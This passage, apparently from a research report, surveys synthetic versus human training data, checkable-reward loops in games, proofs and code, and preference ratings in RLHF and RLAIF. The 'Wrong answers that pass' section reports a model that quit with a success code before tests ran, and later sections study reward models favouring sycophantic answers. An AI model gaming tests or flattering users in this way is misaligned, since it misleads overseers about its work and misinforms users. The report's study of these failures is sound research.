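Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. The typical (median) answer was 237 for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, but about 6,000 for ROPES, 17,000 for WANLI and 37,000 for FairytaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories. On WANLI, human examples are therefore the better buy unless each costs more than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. (Ashok and May give a ratio of 73, and state it the wrong way round.)

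These numbers are very rough because a small error in the measured gain greatly changes the estimate. Performance rises with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size of the set. Suppose accuracy rises by one point whenever the set doubles, and adding 200 human examples to 5,000 synthetic ones raises it by two points. Matching that gain would take 15,000 more synthetic examples. If the real gain was only 1.5 points, it would take about 9,000, and if it was 2.5 points, about 23,000.

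Part of the human data's advantage might come from the tests, which used examples from the same human datasets. For instance, people tended to ask about the beginning of a text, while GPT-3.5's questions were spread throughout it and copied more of the wording. To account for this, Ashok and May trained models on some of the claim-checking datasets and tested them on another. More synthetic data still made the results worse, so the models were learning something from human examples beyond the patterns of one dataset.

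WANLI's examples are only partly human, however, since a model wrote them and people only filtered and relabelled them. The 200 examples that were as useful as 17,000 synthetic ones therefore owed their value more to human judgment than to human writing. The fully synthetic sets also relied on people, since every example started from an existing text and the prompts contained human examples.

### Several generators, and a blind spot

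Using several generators might help if the problem is one generator's habits. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had models write alternative answers to 15,000 questions that people had already answered. They fine-tuned Llama models on the human answers, answers from a single Llama model, or answers from four different models.

The researchers measured variety by how well the original Llama could predict what each fine-tuned model wrote. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the original's own answers had an average perplexity of 1.30, where a higher score means less predictable text. The average was 1.26 after training on one generator's answers, 1.38 with four generators and 2.68 with human answers. Training on four generators therefore made the output less predictable than the original's, but the increase was only about 6 per cent of the increase from human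 answers. Less predictable text isn't necessarily better, since gibberish is also hard to predict. But the models trained on four generators also predicted human answers better than those trained on one, which suggests that some of the variety was useful.

Less varied training data does not always worsen a model's systematic errors. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, studied a known error in models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. These models tend to answer yes when the two sentences share all their words, so they may wrongly infer from "the judge thanked the baker" that the baker thanked the judge. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on different amounts of human data, then trained it further on examples generated by another copy of Llama 2. They expected the further training to improve the model's accuracy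 on ordinary pairs and reduce it on pairs where shared words are misleading.

That happened clearly at only one of six starting points, and the training data may explain why. Pairs in which the second sentence reused only words from the first were more than twice as common in the synthetic data, but the answer to them was "yes" about 92 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent in the human data, so the shortcut of answering "yes" worked only slightly more often. When Zhang and Pavlick deliberately built a synthetic set in which it always worked, accuracy on the tricky pairs fell towards zero. Human examples still usually helped more, or did less harm, than ordinary synthetic ones.

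### What would show that human sources are unnecessary

The evidence supports the claim that generated text can be better training data than much of what people put on the web. It is also consistent with the gains depending on human text, but most of these studies were not designed to test that. Nearly all the generated text was based on pages written by people, and every generator had been trained on human writing, so human text was involved whether or not it was needed.

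A direct test would keep the generator, the computing and the amount of text the same, and vary only whether the generator starts from a list of topics or from web pages. If models trained on the passages written from topics did as well as models trained on the rewritten pages, on rare subjects and everyday common sense as well as exam questions, developers would no longer need web pages for rewriting. The poor results of textbooks in the Meta study suggest that developers still need them, but that study used a weak generator from 2023. A current model stores far more knowledge and might do much better.

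If adding original pages to a fully synthetic set did nothing to improve large models, that would also be evidence against the need for human text. The results on word problems come close to this, as do those on mathematics and code, where rewrites alone were best. In fine-tuning, the equivalent evidence would be that better generators eliminated the sharp fall over the last 10 per cent. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe for a whole language model. Even if such a recipe succeeded completely, it would remain unclear how much the generator depended on the human text it had learned from.

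In the hardest test of synthetic data, some researchers first train a language model on abstract patterns that don't come from human text, such as those of cellular automata, in which cells on a grid change according to simple rules. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) concludes that a synthetic first stage still helps larger models, though not by preparing them for grammar. If such patterns could replace a large part of ordinary pretraining, models would need less human text.

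## Games, proofs and code, where generated data can be checked

In a few fields, programs can check a model's output. They can determine who won a game of chess, whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones, and whether code gives the expected output. A developer in these fields can have a model make millions of attempts and train it on the results without anyone reading them. Developers who have a model rewrite web pages can't check every fact in the result, because no program can reliably mark the false sentences in a page about geckos. The case for replacing human data with computing is therefore strongest in fields where programs can check the output.

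### Generating, checking, keeping and training

A developer can train a model on its own attempts that passed a check, have the improved model try again, usually on harder problems, and repeat the cycle. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* describes how OpenAI used this loop in 2022 for a program that proved school olympiad problems. Each new proof became training data, which helped the program prove harder statements.

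The loop works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. A weak generator can therefore be good enough if it gets many tries. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts is right is

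1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

On average, the developer gets about three right answers to a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that scores 5 per cent on a set of problems may always solve the same few and never solve the rest. Making 64 attempts at each problem would then still solve only 5 per cent. The models that estimated coffee consumption each kept giving their own usual answer, so repetition should help less than the formula suggests.

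### What people supplied to four systems

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to search ahead, and the search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training brings the network's choices closer to those of the search, and its predictions closer to the game's actual result. AlphaZero learned from losses as well as wins, since a loss shows which positions are bad. David Silver and colleagues (2018) reported that it played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws.

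AlphaProof, the main example in Silver and Sutton's essay, works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Few problems existed in Lean, so AlphaProof's makers had a language model translate about a million problems into it, from school exercises to olympiad questions, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The model produced many versions of each, which gave them about 80 million formal problems. Some translations were surely wrong, but this did little harm, since AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving whatever the Lean version stated. When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof generates variants and trains on them before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three problems, including the hardest. People translated the competition problems by hand, because a mistranslation would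 have left AlphaProof solving a different problem.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is a language model that reasons in ordinary text. DeepSeek had it answer each problem several times and rewarded answers that matched a key or programs that passed tests. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, training makes that attempt more or less likely in proportion to

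Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 1 of 16 attempts at a problem is right, the right attempt gets a value of +3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing, so someone has to choose problems that the model can sometimes solve. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages because nothing in the reward favoured readability. DeepSeek used thousands of readable examples to fix this in the next model.

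Progress has been fast since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026, two systems that work in Lean had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. In October, OpenAI published 722 research manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. It has published little about how it trained the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model received roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

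| System | Source of the problems | Checker | Other human contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The starting position of the game | The rules | The learning method |
| AlphaProof | About a million human problems, which a model translated | Lean | Human proofs and a pretrained model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mostly people | Answer keys and program tests | A model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
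| OpenAI's unreleased model | People and possibly the model itself | Lean for some results, mathematicians for others | Published mathematics and some editing |

AlphaZero needed the least from people because the rules of chess define both the task and what counts as success. In mathematics, the axioms do not determine which true statements are worth proving. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, which were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this.

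### Wrong answers that pass

A checker that makes few mistakes can still let through a lot of bad data. Suppose it passes every right answer but also 2 per cent of wrong ones. If p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, the share of right answers among those the developer keeps is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a model is right 5 per cent of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.05 / 0.069, or about 72 per cent. With the same checker, the share is 98 per cent for a model that is right half the time and 5 per cent for one that is right once in a thousand attempts. The checker's mistakes therefore matter most on problems that are too hard for the current model, which are the ones the loop is meant to reach.

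A second checker helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Two such checkers that each pass 2 per cent of wrong answers would both pass only 0.04 per cent of them, so over 99 per cent of the kept answers would be right. A second checker that makes the same mistakes as the first catches no further wrong answers.

The 2 per cent can also rise during training, because the model learns to produce whatever passes the tests. If a test is to sort the list 3, 1, 2, for example, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes without sorting anything. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a less obvious case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. A model in training wrote a program that quit with a success code before all the tests had run. This earned the reward, so training reinforced it. Such a model can get steadily better scores while its programs get worse, so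 good tests matter even more in training than in a benchmark.

### Where the information comes from

The data-processing inequality seems to rule out learning anything new this way. In symbols, for a fact X about the world, training data Y and output Z that a model computes from Y alone, it is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model has learned from a rainfall diary that stops on Tuesday. It can write a million entries for Wednesday, but together they contain no more information about Wednesday's rain than the diary did.

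A checker can get past this limit by bringing in outside information. If someone reads a rain gauge on Wednesday and discards every entry that disagrees with it, the remaining entries give the right amount. The gauge supplied that information, even though the model wrote the entries. The output now depends on the checker's verdict V as well as the diary, so the limit becomes I(X; Y, V). If the diary left 16 amounts equally likely, an exact reading adds log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The answer keys used for R1-Zero worked like the gauge, except that people had calculated the answers.

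This explanation doesn't work for Lean, which adds no observations. The axioms already determine whether a proof is valid. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same puzzle for AlphaZero, which used no human games and started from rules that are simple to write down. The standard measures of information imply that it learned almost nothing, yet the trained network is large and plays better than any person. The measures give this result because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect chess from the rules at once. A real learner can't, so it gains from work that a computer has already done.

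Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for such learners, which they call epiplexity. Consider all the programs that can run within a fixed amount of computing, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data:

length of the program + length of the data when encoded with its help

The first length, called epiplexity, measures the structure that a limited learner can extract. The second measures what still looks random to that learner. Training a model and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

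A photograph with shuffled pixels has a lot of randomness and almost no epiplexity. Data from Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, can have a good deal of epiplexity. An observer with unlimited computing power would apply the rules, but a limited one does better by learning about recurring patterns such as gliders, which move across the grid. These patterns aren't in the rules, so a model can learn more structure from the data than a programmer needed to write the program that generated it.

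The inequality still holds, so no amount of computing on the old diary will reveal Wednesday's rain. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure is useful. For example, a model could learn a lot about gliders without getting better at medicine.

### A checker with its own bias

The example of the 2 per cent treats a checker's mistakes as random. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a checker whose mistakes all lean the same way. They used linear regression, like the proofs about replacing and accumulating data. The first model estimates its weights from a small set of real data and generates new examples. The checker has weights of its own, θ_c, and accepts a generated value y for an item with features x if

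|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r controls how strict the checker is and σ_c allows for noise. The next model learns only from the accepted examples.

At first this can reduce the model's error. The first estimate is off by chance because the real dataset is small, and the checker removes the examples furthest from its own estimate, θ_c. The model improves if the checker is reasonably accurate and accepts enough examples. Over more rounds, with enough accepted data, the model's weights converge to θ_c regardless of the original data. A stricter checker speeds this up but does not change the value they converge to.

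Suppose houses in a town really cost 3,000 euros per square metre, but a few unusual sales lead a model to estimate 3,400. An estate agent who believes the price is 2,900 accepts or rejects generated sales, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model's estimate and hers. After seven rounds, the estimate is about 3,005, which is almost exactly right, but further rounds move it towards 2,900. The final error of 100 euros is still much smaller than the original 400. If the agent had believed 2,400, the final error would have been 600, which is larger than the original. A developer who doesn't know the true price can't tell when to stop.

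Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images, and a second network kept the most realistic tenth of its output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a standard image-quality measure, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Without the second network, the images deteriorated badly.

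This gain came from more than the 500 images, because the best checker was trained on all 60,000 and its verdicts passed information from them to the generator. Checkers trained on fewer real images helped less or made the generator worse. The checker also rejected too many of the images that were hard to generate, so checking can lose rare cases, as model collapse does.

In another test, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the checker kept the one-eighth of them that best matched summaries written by people. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Yi and colleagues point out that their theory assumes a single true set of weights, which may not exist for language. But it probably still holds in practice that a developer who trains for many rounds should worry more about the checker's bias than about the original data.

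### The 722 manuscripts

A proof checked in Lean should be free of this problem, since Lean tests whether each step follows logically and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about which theorems are true. About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

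Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one mathematics manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some of the proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

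Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help others judge the unchecked proofs. Suppose the model had written 4,000 proofs, of which 300 were right, and a review let through 2 per cent of the 3,700 wrong ones. The review would pass 74 wrong proofs along with the 300 right ones, so about a fifth of the proofs it passed would be wrong. If the model had instead recognised most of its failures, far fewer wrong proofs would have reached the review.

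A successful Lean check shows only that the Lean statement follows from the axioms and any assumptions in the code. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, 2 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. The code may also contain an extra axiom that assumes part of the result to be proved. These risks are greater when a model writes both the Lean statement and its proof, and no expert reads the statement.

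OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is a more subtle example. It appeared in September with a Lean version, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the two don't match. In one lemma, the Lean version reaches the same conclusion as OpenAI's paper but assumes control of one more derivative, so the Lean check does not establish the paper's lemma. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

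The Lean code and the papers would therefore differ in value as training data. A model could learn to write valid proofs from the Lean code even if the papers were wrong. But training a model to translate between the two using mismatched pairs would teach it to translate badly.

Lean also can't determine whether a result is interesting or a paper is readable. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and thought seven were notable, only one of which had been checked in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that the papers he read cited other people's work better than before.

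### Does this training add ability?

AlphaZero's ability clearly came from self-play, because its network started out playing at random. The source of a language model's mathematical ability is harder to identify, because the model is trained on a great deal of mathematics before it is rewarded for correct solutions. That later training might add new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable.

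In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on checkable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training had made some existing solutions more likely and others less so. Luck could explain part of this on AIME maths problems, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, since 256 random guesses would find the right one 23 per cent of the time. But the pattern also appeared in programming, where a random guess is very unlikely to work.

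*Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), provides more striking evidence for this view. A Qwen model gained 21 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that improvement must have come from what the model already knew. Models from other families gained much less or nothing, so the result may be due more to Qwen than to the method.

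However, in *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model on more varied problems and for much longer than many other studies had. The model learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that it had failed in every attempt before this training. The other studies may therefore have missed abilities that take longer to develop.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any proof. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it would complete the proof about once in 13 attempts. Nobody could have used the ability before this training, even if one could say that training only made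 an existing ability more reliable.

Scientific American reports that the key step in one result from OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Human mathematicians also combine older ideas, and nobody had combined these two. Still, the example suggests that the model's success depended partly on the human literature, as well as on any loop of generating and checking data.

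A forecaster can test the two views by tracking gains as developers keep training the same pretrained model. If training only draws out existing ability, gains should level off once the model reliably solves the problems it could previously solve at least once in hundreds of attempts. Further progress would then need better pretraining, and perhaps more human text. If gains continue well past that point, more computing power and harder problems may be enough to sustain progress.

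### Fields without a cheap checker

A developer who wants 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems has 6.4 million attempts to check. A program that takes one second per attempt could check them all in under two hours on a thousand processors. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, the work would take over 500 working years. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao making this point about training models to write long proofs in ordinary language: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

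Yet a month later, in July 2025, an OpenAI model wrote such proofs for five of the six olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had to grade the proofs. OpenAI said it was a general reasoning model, not one built for the competition, so skills that a model learns on work that is easy to check may carry over to work that is harder to check. But OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from such transfer.

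Research-level proofs are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by specialists, and said it was hard to establish whether its proofs were correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the proofs were likely correct, but that experts had rejected one OpenAI had been confident about. In October, OpenAI claimed to have a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

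Outside mathematics, programming and games, an easy check usually covers only part of what people want. A program can confirm that a bridge design meets a formula for strength, but not that the ground under it is as firm as the surveyors reported. A chemistry simulator can rule out many useless molecules, but only experiments can show whether a drug is safe, and some side effects take years to appear. In history, a program can check whether a quotation appears in a letter, but not whether the writer was joking.

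Even experts may disagree about which answer is best in essays, advice, teaching and much of law and management. Yi and colleagues note that many kinds of training have no reliable automatic reward, and that scoring an image or open-ended writing with a single number is subjective. Developers can still run the loop by having a person or another model check the answers. The model will then move towards the checker's preferences, including any that the model's users do not share.

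## Ratings of model answers by people and by other models

No program can determine which of two condolence letters is kinder, or whether advice about changing careers is sensible. To improve such answers, developers train models on preference ratings, in which a rater judges one answer better than another. People made nearly all of these ratings at first, but other models now make many of them.

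### How choices become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference ratings and use them to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

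Suppose a user asks how to sleep better. Answer A is a short paragraph and answer B is a list with headings, and the rater clicks on A. The click doesn't record why she preferred A or by how much. The reward model turns many such clicks into scores by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training minimises −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), averaged over all the ratings, so it raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

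The reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated, so a limited number of ratings can guide training on many more answers. But if raters tend to choose the longer answer regardless of its content, the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

### Agreement, length and a confident tone

How much raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two raters judging which of two arguments was more persuasive made the same choice only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. By contrast, the scores of nine people who rated model answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967.

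Raters can disagree even when they are careful. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why raters disagreed in two datasets. The reasons included differences in personal taste, in how they like answers organised, and in whether they thought a model should refuse a request.

Raters also share biases, which more ratings can't average out. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers score the overall quality of model answers and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers.

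Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. Part of this may reflect real quality, since a good answer often sounds confident because its content is right. But a reward model trained on these scores would learn to reward the tone as well as the content.

Length also affected ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. Longer answers scored higher, even though the researchers had told the models to write no more than 50 words. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, so raters were mostly responding to something else.

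### Rewards for flattery

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human ratings encourage this, using HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings from Anthropic. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

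Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI ratings. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that corrected the mistake. The model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

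These results are from 2023. Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model judge both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They did this for three sets of human ratings: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions and vote; and Community Alignment, which comes from paid raters in five countries.

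| Ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time in the first two sets and 52 per cent in Community Alignment, a real but modest preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which is reassuring if it holds in general.

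This does not hold for every kind of claim in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals and relationships. One such invalid claim might be that it is fine to read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair. For claims like these, the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. One plausible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters were often judging answers to their own claims. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the models more.

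One reason for caution about the comparison is that three of the researchers had also worked on Community Alignment, the dataset that did best. Another is that the judge was a model, although it matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

### Replacing raters with models

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same steps as RLHF, but a model rates the answers instead of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that the reward model then learns to predict the rating model's choices and picks up its biases.

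Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a list of written principles. Lambert describes two ways the method produces training data. In the first, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle, and rewrites it. The model repeats this with other principles, and the final versions become examples for fine-tuning. In the second, a model reads two answers and a principle and chooses the answer that follows the principle better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, as they would use human ratings.

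The best-known direct comparison of human and model ratings is *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023). They trained small models with rewards based on either human ratings or a larger model's ratings. People then judged these models' outputs against those of a baseline model trained with neither reward.

| What people judged | Trained on human ratings | Trained on AI ratings |
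|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: share of answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the model trained on AI ratings to the one trained on human ratings 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent of the time for helpful conversation, so neither was clearly better. The rating model tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues reduced this bias by showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

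This is good evidence that a model can replace raters when most people would make similar choices, but weaker evidence for contested choices, because the tasks were mainly summarising Reddit posts and holding ordinary conversations. When the researchers measured how often AI ratings of summaries matched human ones, they kept only pairs on which the human rater had a strong preference. People also made the final judgments in every comparison, so the study didn't test whether developers need people to evaluate the result, only whether they need them to make the training data.

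AI ratings are much cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference rating costs a dollar or more, while a rating from a strong model costs less than a cent. At those prices, the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment would cost at least $233,000 with human raters and under $2,400 with a model.

Developers still pay people to rate answers. For Claude 2, Anthropic used human ratings of helpfulness and AI ratings of harmlessness. Nvidia has combined human ratings from the data company Scale AI with feedback from models. Some researchers send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Lambert reports that many companies regard human ratings as a competitive advantage, but that nobody has properly studied whether these ratings give finer control over a finished product. The companies' spending shows that they expect a benefit, but a controlled comparison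 would be stronger evidence that there is one.

### Facts, rules and trade-offs

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her 82-year-old father, who has fallen twice, should move into a care home. Answer A recommends that he stay in his house with a daily carer, and answer B recommends the move. If either answer gives the wrong price for a care home, a price list can show the error. If the developer has a rule against diagnosing illnesses, anyone who understands the rule can check whether an answer breaks it. But people who agree about the prices, the rule and the risk of another fall may still disagree about how much risk his independence is worth. A rater who chooses between A and B combines all of these judgments in a single choice.

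Unaided ratings, from people or models, are a poor way to check facts. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors in confident answers, and Claude 2's reward model often gave the higher score to a persuasive falsehood. It is better to look up a fact, such as a price, or to run a program, as with Lean proofs and software tests. A model can take over this checking when it has a reliable source and people occasionally review its results. The evidence for this is strongest in mathematics and programming, where models have found many errors in answer keys that experts had approved.

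Models are also good at applying rules that people have agreed on. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judged whether answers broke particular rules in a written rubric. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts and a model applied a coding scheme to the work of AI systems. The table also includes the judgments of persuasiveness, which had no such rule.

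| Study | Two people agreed | The model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 72.0% (with the majority) |

The small difference in EUDAIMONIA could easily be due to chance, because it rests on 90 comparisons between people and 180 between people and the model. The persuasiveness result looks more impressive than it is, because a majority view is easier to match than one person's. It is fairer to compare the model's 72 per cent with 65 per cent, the average share of raters who were in the majority. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compares models with clinically trained experts on emotional support, similarly warns about using averaged ratings as the standard.

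Crowd workers can agree with human coders less than models do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement on texts from 14 research papers, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.329 with the human coders, and crowd workers scored 0.199. Both scores are low, so the models' higher score does not make them reliable on these tasks.

For trade-offs such as the one between the father's safety and his independence, a model may correctly predict that most people would prefer answer A. It may also explain both sides better than most raters could, but neither ability makes the people who prefer answer B wrong.

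### When 60 per cent prefer one answer

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A, in which the father stays at home, and 40 per cent prefer B. The gap in scores that fits these ratings is

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A language model that maximises the reward will always give answer A, because A has the higher score. B would do equally well only if the two scores were equal.

More ratings make the developer much more certain that 60 per cent prefer A, but the model still never gives B, the answer the minority prefers. The 95 per cent interval for the gap is about 0 to 0.8 with 100 ratings and 0.37 to 0.45 with 10,000.

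In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If that model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.41 / β))

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, this is 60 per cent, the same as the raters' split. When β is 0.1, it is 98 per cent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the minority's answer practically disappears, preference collapse.

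Always giving A would be right if the 40 per cent who chose B had made a mistake, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they did. Suppose everyone prefers A, but each rater clicks on the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Two raters will then agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), exactly as they would if 60 per cent of people firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. Raters who misclick this often would repeat their own choice only 52 per cent of the time, while raters with firm preferences would nearly always repeat it.

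Many datasets, such as HH-RLHF, can't show disagreement between raters because only one person rated each prompt. Others have left out items on which raters disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the original release of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 excluded items with strong disagreement. This is sensible if disagreement is mostly error, but it also removes the questions on which people have different values.

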